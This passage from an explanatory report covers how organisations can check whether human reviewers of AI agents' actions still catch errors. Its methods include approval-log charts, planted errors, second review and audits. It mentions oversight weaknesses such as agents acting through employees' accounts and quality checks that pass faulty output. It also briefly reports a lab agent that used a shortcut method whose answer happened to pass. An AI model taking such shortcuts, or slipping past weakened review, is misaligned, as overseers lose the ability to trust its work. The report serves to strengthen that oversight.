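The 27% comes from a single team of three, so we can infer little from it about other companies. But wherever agents work through employees' accounts, a falling decision time may reflect the agent's speed rather than the reviewer's habits. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and accepting a person's decision only through a channel that no agent can use.

### Which signals separated good review from poor

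In an experiment published in October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues compared several such signals with people's actual success. The 36 participants had at least basic Python skills, and each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect: the code was wrong but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

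In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could discover this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants completed two rounds, each with one task of each kind, and saw their results after the first. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The feedback may have made them more careful, but they also had more practice by the second round.

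The signals compare as follows:

| Signal | Silent defect resolved | Silent defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Own rating of thoroughness, out of 5 | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Confidence in round one, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in round two, out of 5 | 4.22 | 3.94 |

Participants' confidence was almost useless for identifying failures. They rated it at 4 or 5 in 79% of the failures, so a confidence question on an approval form would reveal very little.

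Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks in which they caught the defect, and a larger share of that time passed without typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. However, the times seem to include correcting the code, which only people who had found the defect needed to do. Some of the extra time may have resulted from finding the defect rather than helped them find it.

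Time was also a poor predictor of success across tasks. The refund task had the highest success rate, at 75%, and the shortest average time, at about 6 minutes. A scheduling task took almost 9 minutes on average, and only one of 12 participants resolved it. A single minimum review time for every kind of action would therefore make little sense. Comparing a reviewer's time with their own earlier times on similar work would be more useful.

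Ratings of thoroughness should also be compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But participants who generally gave high ratings did not check more than those who gave low ones.

A count of checks would not have shown how well participants reviewed. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants checked more than the study required, such as by rerunning the supplied example. Only 35 of these efforts produced evidence that could expose the defect, and in five of those the participant misread it. The share of tasks with extra checking was about 92% in the first round and 91% in the second, but the success rate nearly doubled because participants made better checks.

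Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not reliably differ between caught and missed defects. Typing speed and cursor movement did not help distinguish them either, and gaze patterns were inconsistent.

The order of the tasks may have mattered. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. This would fit a brief rise in alertness that ends after one correct task. But the 11 tasks came from just six people, and overall success was about the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

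Participants repaired short programs with little at stake, so the exact times don't carry over to other kinds of review, such as approving payments. The finding that confidence is a weak signal is more likely to carry over, because people who miss an error usually have no reason to feel unsure.

### When a measure becomes a target

Dissanayake's participants had nothing to gain by appearing slow. If a company required its reviewers to spend at least three minutes on each invoice, some would open the invoice and do something else until the time was up. The log would then show longer reviews, even though the reviewers were not reading any better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

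Other measures are just as easy to satisfy. A reviewer who had to reject 6% of invoices could pick them at random, which would keep the rejection rate steady but catch only about 6% of the wrong invoices and hold up many good ones. Requiring long comments is no safer, because an agent can now write them.

A target can mislead even if nobody cheats. At the firm that wanted to double its output, He et al. checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, and found that the added pull requests were larger. But the target measured merged pull requests per engineer, which did not show the shift from human to automated review.

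The objection is strong against quotas and bonuses but weaker against using the log to decide where to look more closely. A company can track several measures without rewarding any of them, and have someone reread a sample of decisions when several change at once. Reviewers could still fake all the measures, but they would have less reason to. A test with seeded errors is harder to pass without reading, so the company can use the log to choose when to run one.

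### A chart for a falling rejection rate

Suppose a reviewer handles 100 escalated actions a month and normally rejects 6% of them. The company wants to detect a drop to 2% quickly. Monthly totals are a poor guide because even if the rate hasn't changed, about one month in 18 will have two or fewer rejections.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, combines the evidence from all decisions instead of starting afresh each month. According to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, hospitals often use this kind of chart to monitor surgeons. Each result gets a score, which is the logarithm of how likely that result is at the changed rate divided by how likely it is at the normal rate. For the reviewer, the scores are:

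score for an approval = ln(0.98 / 0.94) ≈ +0.042

score for a rejection = ln(0.02 / 0.06) ≈ −1.10

An approval is only slightly more likely at the lower rejection rate, so it adds little. A rejection is three times as likely at the normal rate, so it takes away much more. After each decision, the company adds the score to the running sum, and if the result is negative, it sets the sum to zero:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + score)

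If the alarm level is 4, the chart might develop like this:

| Decisions | Sum afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 |
| 10 approvals | 0.42 |
| 1 rejection | 0, instead of −0.68 |
| 50 approvals | 2.08 |
| 1 rejection | 0.99 |
| 73 approvals | 4.03, which triggers the alarm |

*Debate*, an article that compares methods of monitoring surgical performance, explains that the sum never goes below zero because a long run of good results would otherwise offset a later decline and delay the chart's response. Similarly, a reviewer who was strict all spring should still set off the alarm by approving everything in the summer.

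At the new rejection rate of 2%, the sum rises by an average of 0.98 × 0.042 − 0.02 × 1.10 ≈ 0.019 per decision, so it would take roughly 210 decisions to go from zero to 4. The actual average is about 180, because early rejections can't push the sum below zero.

At the normal rate of 6%, the sum tends to fall back towards zero, but a lucky run of approvals will sometimes carry it to 4. A higher alarm level makes such false alarms rarer and real ones slower:

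| Alarm level | Average decisions until the alarm at a 2% rejection rate | Average decisions between false alarms at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 125 | about 900 |
| 4 | about 180 | about 2,750 |
| 5 | about 230 | about 8,000 |

For a reviewer who makes 100 decisions a month, a level of 4 detects weaker review after a little under two months and gives a false alarm about every 27 months. Raising the level to 5 delays detection by two weeks and makes false alarms about a third as frequent. If an alarm only leads someone to reread 20 past decisions, a level of 3 may be good enough.

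A company can also set the alarm level according to the risk of a false alarm it is willing to accept. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes software that does this by simulation. In its example, a hospital performs one operation a day and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. For the reviewer with 1,200 decisions a year, the same 5% limit would require an alarm level of about 6, and a real change would then take nearly three months to detect.

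The basic chart treats all actions as equally likely to deserve rejection. If the reviewer starts to receive more invoices from trusted suppliers, rejections will fall and the chart may raise a false alarm. *Debate* describes a version that accounts for each patient's expected risk of death, and the same formula works for invoices. If reviewers normally reject one in five invoices from new suppliers, approving one would add about 0.15 to the sum. Approving one of a type they reject only 1% of the time would add less than 0.01.

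The chart detects a change from the normal rate but doesn't show whether that rate was good enough to begin with, so someone who has approved almost everything since the first day will never trigger it. An alarm could also mean that the agent has improved.

### Monitoring individual reviewers

A separate chart for each reviewer gives the clearest signal, but it also records how quickly and how strictly each employee works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. It leaves open how to balance this risk against the benefits.

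The company has a legitimate interest in knowing whether its approval step works, and it often needs the log for its auditors anyway. The records may also help reviewers by showing that their workload has doubled. But using the log to judge staff would also make it less useful for detecting decay, because people who expect the figures to affect their pay or their job have a strong reason to manipulate them.

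Publishing only team totals would protect individuals, but it can hide individual changes that cancel out. The 400 GitHub reviewers, for example, did not all change in the same direction. Yu and colleagues replaced the reviewers' names with codes and reported only overall patterns. That works for a study of that size, but in a team of three, everyone would still know which reviewer was which.

A reasonable compromise would be to show each reviewer their own chart and give managers only the team's figures. Yu and colleagues suggest a similar dashboard that shows reviewers their approval rates alongside defects found later. Someone outside the reviewer's line of management could follow up individual alarms, first checking the reviewer's workload and recent changes to the agent. The company could also agree the rules with staff in advance, ban using the data in performance reviews and delete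 detailed timings after a few months. Nobody seems to have tested whether these safeguards work.

Gaze and heart-rate data were the most intrusive measures in Dissanayake's experiment and among the least useful, so there is little reason to collect them as well.

A single alarm is also too unreliable to count against a reviewer. If 20 reviewers each make 100 decisions a month and all stay as strict as before, an alarm level of 4 will still falsely flag one of them about every six weeks.

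## How can an organisation test whether its reviewers still catch errors?

Approval logs don't show the errors that reviewers miss, and real errors are usually too few to measure the catch rate precisely. Suppose ten of 1,000 actions are wrong and reviewers reject eight of them. The organisation sees those eight but can't tell whether reviewers missed two others or 20. Even if someone later found all ten errors, catching eight of them would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

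An organisation can plant known errors in the review queue and count how many the reviewer rejects, which measures the catch rate directly. It can also have a second person judge a sample of past decisions afresh, which can uncover kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

### Planting errors in the queue

A seeded error is a bad item that an organisation deliberately places in the review queue to see whether the reviewer rejects it. The item has no real effect, even if approved. Anthropic ran one such test, in which each of its 1,053 testers saw a single dangerous command. A company has to repeat the test to find out whether review is getting worse.

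Seeded errors work best when they copy mistakes the agent has already made. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgement in science, recommends working out the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and then making one known change. The invoice company could take an old invoice it knows was correct and change one digit of the supplier's account number. If reviewers have to give a reason for each rejection, the company can also see whether they found the changed digit or objected to something else.

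A second person should check every seeded error before it is used in a test. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in research papers to test AI reviewers. Of the 40 errors checked by hand, 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two were not errors. On a set like that, a person who caught every valid error might score only 83%.

The seeded errors should include both easy and hard ones. If all are blatant, even a careless reviewer may catch most of them, and a decline will barely show. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used subtle, clear and blatant errors, spread them over several copies of each paper so that no copy had too many, and kept a clean copy to measure false alarms. Some seeded errors should be omissions, such as an invoice that leaves out an agreed discount. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that omissions may be especially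 hard to spot because the reader must notice what is missing.

Approving a seeded error must have no real effect. Each seeded payment needs a marker that the reviewer can't see, and the payment software must block any payment that carries it, whatever the reviewer decides. Without this, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* puts it, a failed check "converts a test into an incident". The company should first test the block with a one-cent invoice payable to itself. It should also keep seeded errors out of its accounts, its approval statistics and any data used to train the agent. If the test temporarily alters a genuine request, the reviewer must see the original afterwards and decide on that too.

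The software should choose at random when to insert each test error, and whoever writes the errors should not review them. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when. After each test, they should learn whether they caught the error and, if not, what they missed. This feedback may also improve their work, which may be one reason Dissanayake's participants did better in their second round.

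Planting errors in the review queue tests only the reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting them throughout an agent's activity and measuring how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. If the escalation rule sends 70% of planted errors to a reviewer who rejects 80% of those, the system stops only 56%. A company that tested only the reviewer would measure the 80% rejection rate but miss the 30% of errors that its approval threshold never sends for review.

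### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have used seeded errors on a large scale through threat image projection, in which software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag's image again with the fake removed; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a system that also tells screeners when they have missed a fake.

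*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at one international airport between mid-2015 and mid-2019. The system added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that it monitored their performance.

The researchers compared these results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose catch rate on fakes was one standard deviation higher had about one and a half times the odds of finding the real item. An earlier study had found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this much larger study considerably strengthens the case for seeding.

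The absolute figures were less trustworthy, because screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fakes. Similarly, a reviewer who catches 90% of seeded errors may not catch 90% of real ones. The seeded-error catch rate is better suited to comparing reviewers or tracking changes over time.

The screeners' average catch rate rose over the four years, which is rare long-term evidence on whether reviewers get worse. But the screeners may have become familiar with the fake images, since the airport replaced as little as 10% of them a year. Better training or hiring could also explain the rise. The study had no comparison group of untested screeners, so it can't show whether the tests and feedback prevented a decline.

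As scores rose, they also became less useful for telling screeners apart, because most were close to the maximum. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%. If a company reuses the same 50 bad invoices, its reviewers' scores will approach the maximum sooner, because they will start to recognise the invoices.

### Tests of people who review AI output

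Several experiments have planted errors in AI output, and people missed many of them. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of them with serious errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. One draft attributed a child's diabetic emergency to a stomach bug, and only five doctors noticed the error. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

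*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Because the AI's suggestion can influence reviewers this much, a seeded error should come with the kind of confident explanation the agent normally gives. Without one, a bad invoice may be easier to reject than a real mistake.

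Both experiments were one-off simulations, so they can't show whether people get worse over months. Pistillo and colleagues report that no leading AI developer has published a seeded-error test of the people who review its internal agents. Apollo Research, where they work, has run such tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors. By contrast, US clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results are withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

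### Judging past decisions again

Seeded errors test only for mistakes that someone thought of. To look for others, an organisation can draw a random sample of past decisions and have a second person decide each case afresh, without knowing the first decision, who made it or what happened afterwards.

*SecondChance* (2026) used this kind of review to check an AI's assessment of ten conversations with AI agents. Two people worked separately, judged each action by what the agent knew at the time, and could answer "Unsure" when the record did not settle a question. They agreed on all 60 answers, but according to the paper, ten cases are too few to validate the method. A second reviewer who sees only the original information can judge whether the first decision was reasonable. To judge whether it was correct, they may also need documents that the first reviewer never opened.

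Suppose a second reviewer at the invoice company judges 200 past decisions:

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approved | 180 | 8 | 188 |
| First reviewer rejected | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 186 | 14 | 200 |

The two agree on 186 decisions, or 93%. But both approve almost everything, so they would agree on about 88% even if each picked their rejections at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

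kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.930 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 0.42 is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so the reviewers often disagree about which invoices to reject, but it doesn't show which of them is right. A third person therefore has to examine the 20 invoices that at least one of them rejected. Suppose ten of these are wrong, including six that both reviewers rejected and two that each rejected alone. The first reviewer caught six of the eight wrong invoices that the second found, so the first reviewer's catch rate appears to be 75%.

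This estimate assumes that the two reviewers tend to miss different errors. If neither of them compares account numbers, and five of the invoices both approved had the wrong account, the sample contained 15 errors. The first reviewer caught eight of those, or 53%, but the table would look the same.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gives an example of such a shared blind spot, though its reviewers were AI systems. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had made each of the seven errors that every system missed by deleting information from a paper. Adding reviewers can help a lot, but it helps less if they all overlook the same thing. The invoice company should choose a second reviewer with different training and use seeded errors to test for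 blind spots it suspects.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a related check that doesn't rely only on a second opinion. For a random sample of AI outputs, a company would record what human review each one received, what defects it had and when they were found. If more defects are found only after approval, review may be getting weaker, though the agent may also be making more mistakes.

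### Lost ability or reluctance to reject?

A reviewer's catch rate may fall because they no longer recognise errors, or because they have become reluctant to reject anything. Signal detection theory helps separate these causes by taking false alarms into account as well. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) explains the theory's basic idea, which is that each item gives the reviewer some evidence that something is wrong. Bad items give more evidence on average, but some acceptable ones look suspicious and some bad ones look fine. The reviewer rejects an item when the evidence exceeds a personal cut-off.

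Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from bad items and from acceptable ones, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −1.28 for 10%. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate therefore has a sensitivity of about 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12.

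| Situation | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| Reluctant to reject | 50% | 1.7% | 2.12 |
| Less able to recognise errors | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |

The reluctant reviewer can still tell good invoices from bad ones as well as before, so more training would probably help little. The company should find out what discourages this reviewer from rejecting invoices, such as a deadline or complaints about delayed payments, and show them which errors they approved. The reviewer whose sensitivity has fallen may need practice at matching invoices to orders, better information on the screen or help with unfamiliar suppliers.

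A low sensitivity can also mean that the reviewer isn't reading everything. Suppose the original reviewer examines half the invoices as carefully as before and approves the rest unread. Their catch rate falls to 40% and their false alarm rate to 5%, which gives a d′ of 1.39. This reviewer is as able as before but needs more time or fewer invoices.

Testing the same person under different conditions can show whether they still have the skill to catch errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* recommends comparing a reviewer's performance in ordinary conditions with their performance when explicitly told to look for errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers AI systems that build and test software, recommends measuring how many seeded faults a reviewer catches without the machine's help. If the invoice reviewer catches 80% of errors when told to look for them but only 40% in ordinary work,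 their skill is probably intact.

The formula itself also needs some caution. Sterchi and colleagues analysed an experiment that instructed 31 airport screeners to reject bags more readily. Their d′ fell, although an instruction shouldn't make anyone worse at recognising weapons. A related measure, which gives less weight to false alarms, stayed constant:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(catch rate) − s × z(false alarm rate))

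The factor s reflects how much more the evidence varies for bad items than for harmless ones. If it varies equally, s is 1 and dₐ equals d′. A second experiment, with 124 screeners, suggested an s of 0.5, perhaps because some weapons are much harder to spot than others. Sterchi and colleagues recommend always reporting dₐ with s set to 0.5 alongside d′. For the reluctant reviewer in the table, dₐ falls from 1.88 to 1.34, so on this measure they have also lost some ability. Wrong invoices also vary in how hard they are to spot, but the right value of s for approving agents' actions is unknown. If the two measures disagree, the company should rely more on the test under different conditions.

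To use either measure, the company needs a false alarm rate. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate one because screeners also stop many bags for other reasons, such as liquids over the permitted limit. The invoice company can calculate one more easily, because it can investigate every rejection and count the invoices that turn out to be acceptable.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

The number depends mostly on how large a fall the company wants to detect. Suppose it compares catch rates from two periods and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of seeded errors needed in each period is then:

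n = [1.645 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

Here, a is the earlier catch rate, b is the later one and m is their average. The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. If the earlier catch rate is 80%, the formula gives:

| Later catch rate | Seeded errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 70% | 231 |
| 60% | 64 |
| 50% | 31 |
| 40% | 18 |

The errors in both periods should be equally difficult, because a harder second set will look like a decline in review. One solution is to write 128 errors at the start, split them at random into two sets of 64, and keep the second set for later. If the agent develops new kinds of mistake in the meantime, the company can test reviewers on those separately.

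A busy software team may answer 5,000 permission requests a month, so 64 seeded errors would add little more than 1%. The invoice reviewer sees only 100 invoices a month. At three seeded errors a month, about the rate airports use, collecting 64 results would take 21 months. To finish in six months, the company would need about 11 seeded errors a month, and one in ten invoices in the queue would be fake.

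A company can combine the results of several reviewers who do the same work, but the combined results will describe the team and not each person. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 fakes per person to sort individual screeners roughly into better and worse performers. Decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, should be based on considerably more.

### What small teams can do

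A company with one or two reviewers can still detect a large fall in the share of errors they catch. Suppose it plants 20 errors over a year and investigates if the reviewer catches 12 or fewer. If the catch rate is still 80%, the chance of a false alarm is 3%. The company would have an 87% chance of detecting a fall to 50% and a 98% chance of detecting a fall to 40%, but it would miss a fall to 60% about four times in ten.

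A small team shouldn't conclude much from one missed seeded error, because a reviewer with a steady catch rate of 80% will miss at least one of five about two-thirds of the time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a missed seeded error as direct evidence of degraded judgement, and suggests that it could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break takes little time and may be sensible after a single miss, but retraining should wait for more evidence.

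The company can also test reviewers outside the live queue, for example by giving them 30 prepared invoices one afternoon every six months. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology trainees, argues that AI-written cases make such tests affordable and safe. An afternoon test mainly measures how well people review when they are paying attention. The radiologists in the mammogram study missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic. A poor score is a clear warning, but reviewers who score well may still be careless in everyday review.

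In a very small team, everyone may know who writes the seeded errors and guess when they will appear. An external accountant could write them instead, or recheck a sample of the largest past payments.

### Do the tests distort the result or harm trust?

People miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common, so seeding may raise the catch rate it is meant to measure. If one real invoice in 1,000 is wrong and the company adds 30 seeded errors, about 97% of the bad invoices in the queue will be fake. Airports count the higher catch rate as a benefit, because screeners stay more alert to real threats too. But a company that tests for one month and then stops can't assume that the result still applies. Reviewers can also miss many errors when only a few are seeded. In the mammogram study, radiologists missed many of the cancers that the researchers had slipped into their normal work.

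Unrealistic seeded errors can also inflate the catch rate. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine X-ray images of bags with and without fake threats. In about one image in six, the fake lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimate that this raised the overall catch rate by only about one percentage point. The contents of the bags mattered much more, as the catch rate was about ten points lower when the researchers left out bags that were easy to search.

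Seeded errors should therefore look real and be as hard to find as real ones. The invoice company should hide some of them in long invoices from unfamiliar suppliers, where a real mistake would be hard to find. It can also mix seeded errors with past real ones and ask someone who knows about the tests to pick out the fakes. If that person does clearly better than chance, the company should make the fakes more realistic.

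Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake. If the invoice reviewer rejects an invoice that isn't a test, the software should not reveal this until someone has investigated the objection.

Staff may resent the tests, especially if managers use them to punish people. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and the European Union requires extra training for those below a set level. The invoice company has less reason to act on individual scores, because at three seeded errors a month it would take almost three years to collect the 100 results needed for even a rough comparison between individuals. It can apply the same safeguards as for approval logs, such as keeping the results out of performance reviews. Reviewers should also be able to challenge a seeded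 error they consider unfair. Seven of the 40 errors in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* were invalid or ambiguous, which suggests that reviewers will sometimes be right.

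## How does an audit tell a better agent from a worse reviewer?

Suppose the invoice company's reviewer wrongly rejects only 2% of acceptable invoices, fewer than in the earlier example. At launch, 5% of the escalated invoices are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those, which gives an approval rate of 94.1%. A year later it is about 97.6%. The agent may have become much better, or the reviewer much worse:

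| | Error rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate | Escaped errors | Wrong payments per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 5% | 80% | 2% | 94.1% | 1% | 8,000 euros |
| Better agent | 0.5% | 80% | 2% | 97.6% | 0.1% | 800 euros |
| Weaker reviewer | 5% | 30% | 1% | 97.6% | 3.5% | 18,000 euros |

The last column includes the small payments that nobody reviews. The better agent has cut losses by 90%, while the weaker reviewer has let them rise far above the 10,000 euros a month that the board accepts. Yet the approval rates in the two cases differ by less than 0.1 percentage points.

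The approval rate depends on three unknown quantities:

approval rate = 1 − (error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate)

An auditor who knows the catch rate and the false alarm rate can rearrange this to find the error rate. The rejection rate is 1 minus the approval rate:

error rate = (rejection rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works only with the reviewer's current rates. If the reviewer has weakened but the auditor still uses the rates measured at launch, the estimate is (2.45% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or about 0.6%. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the vendor's agent had improved.

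Fresh figures help, but they aren't always enough. With the weaker reviewer, the auditor divides by 29 percentage points instead of 78, so small mistakes in the inputs change the result more. If the false alarm rate could be between 0.5% and 2%, the agent's error rate could be between 1.6% and 6.6%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied the same problem in AI systems that grade other AI systems' answers. One judge's catch rate and its false alarm rate on correct answers were 38 percentage points apart for one model's biology answers but only 9 points apart for another's. Calibrating the judge on one model and using that calibration to compare two could make the worse model look better. A human invoice reviewer may also find one model's mistakes harder to spot than another's, so a catch rate measured before a model update may not hold afterwards.

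The formula is undefined when a check rejects nothing, because the catch rate and false alarm rate are both zero, which leaves zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives an example from an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human review found 23 distinct defects.

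When their 400 GitHub reviewers became more approving, Yu and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of whether the reviewers or the agents had changed. Among people who had reviewed several agents, approvals rose by similar amounts for three of the four agents, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points, which suggests that the reviewers changed. Approvals also seemed to follow the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date. But every agent received updates during those months, and reviewers gained experience over the same period, so Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the code had improved. It would have been more informative to have experts check a few hundred pull requests drawn at random from the beginning and end of the period.

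### Three measurements

An audit has to measure the agent and the reviewer separately, then compare the resulting harm with what the organisation currently accepts.

To measure the agent's error rate, an expert with plenty of time checks a random sample of its proposed actions without seeing the reviewer's decisions. Among 200 escalated invoices, the expert should find about ten wrong ones if the agent is unchanged and about one if it has improved. If the auditor takes four or more to mean that the agent has not improved, the chance of a wrong conclusion is below 2% in either case. At 10 euros per check, the sample costs 2,000 euros.

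The company can measure the reviewer by planting errors in the queue. Twenty are enough to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 30%. If the auditor takes 12 or more catches to indicate the higher rate and fewer to indicate the lower, the risk of confusing the two is about 1% or less. The expert's sample is less suitable for measuring the catch rate because it contains at most about ten wrong invoices, and only about one if the agent has improved. But Reid and colleagues suggest comparing the expert's unhurried judgements with what reviewers caught under their normal workload, which shows the kinds of mistake reviewers miss.

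The auditor also needs the current risk tolerance, confirmed by the people who own the risk.

Experts sometimes flag correct work as wrong, and these false alarms distort the measured error rate most when real errors are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains this for AI labelling of rule-breaking content. If 0.5% of invoices are wrong, and an expert catches them all but also flags 1% of the correct ones, the measured error rate will be about 1.5%, three times the true rate. A second person should therefore try to refute each error the expert reports. When Zhang and colleagues applied a check of this kind to 147 suspected problems, only 85 held up.

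The expert should also check how the agent reached its result. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly's speed to represent the whole group when it should have averaged the speeds of all the flies, and the answer happened to be close enough to pass. An invoice agent that copies last month's amount will likewise be right until the price changes. The expert should record such cases separately, because the payment is correct but the method makes future wrong payments more likely.

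### Reading the results

The following table compares the measurements with those at launch. Harm includes both escaped errors and wrong actions that nobody reviewed:

| Agent's error rate | Catch rate | Harm against current tolerance | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Unchanged | Within | The agent has improved, and less review may be justified |
| Unchanged | Lower | Above | Review has weakened and oversight has decayed |
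| Lower | Lower | Within | The better agent is hiding weaker review |
| Higher | Unchanged | Above | The agent has become worse, or its work harder |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Above, because volume or amounts have grown | The threshold no longer fits the workload |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Above, because the tolerance has fallen | The threshold no longer fits the tolerance |
| Unchanged | Low since launch | Above | Review never worked as assumed |

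If the agent's error rate and the share of errors the reviewer catches have both fallen, the reviewer may be catching less because the agent improved, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The company is safe for now, but it should test its reviewer again before the next model update.

A lower catch rate doesn't prove the reviewer is careless. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, points out that badly designed screens and too little time can also keep people from noticing a problem. If a new approval screen hides the supplier's account number, even a diligent reviewer will miss a changed digit.

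Sometimes the results won't clearly match any row. For example, a drop in the catch rate from 80% at launch to 65% now could easily be chance if each figure is based on only 20 seeded errors. The auditor should then report that the audit was inconclusive and test with more seeded errors. If harm is above the tolerance, however, the company has to act before it knows the cause.

### Running the audit

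Accountants have long had to test whether managers really review the figures they sign, and much of their method carries over to AI agents. COSO's *Guidance on Monitoring Internal Control Systems* (2009), from a US private-sector body that publishes widely used principles for internal control, recommends starting from a baseline, meaning evidence that a control works at a known time. Later evaluations can then concentrate on what has changed. For the invoice company, the baseline at launch should include:

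- the agent's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate, with the number of cases behind each
- the number and average value of payments above and below the threshold
- the model version, instructions, tools and permissions
- the threshold, any exceptions and the board's tolerance
- who reviews, how many invoices they handle and how long they take

Without baseline figures, an audit can show that losses are too high today but not whether the reviewer has got worse. An organisation that never recorded a baseline needs a fuller first evaluation, which becomes the baseline for the next one.

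The auditor then decides what to cover. COSO advises prioritizing controls whose failure could do serious damage before any other control revealed it. For the invoice company, these are the controls on the largest payments and on changes to bank details. The scope should also include payments below the threshold and payments to suppliers exempt from approval, which together may cause more harm than anything the reviewer sees.

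An audit can also test whether an objection stops the action. In a later set of 220 conversations with the coffee-ordering agent, the AI judge noted a suspected fault in 125, but the quality check again passed all of them. The software didn't use the judge's notes and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. An auditor at the invoice company could reject a one-cent test invoice and see whether the payment still goes out.

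The auditor should draw the sample from the agent's record of actions, because the approval log leaves out payments that bypassed review. The people under audit shouldn't learn in advance which cases the auditor will examine, since they could tidy the paperwork. Checking every rejected invoice is also worthwhile, because there are only two or three a month and they are needed to estimate the false alarm rate.

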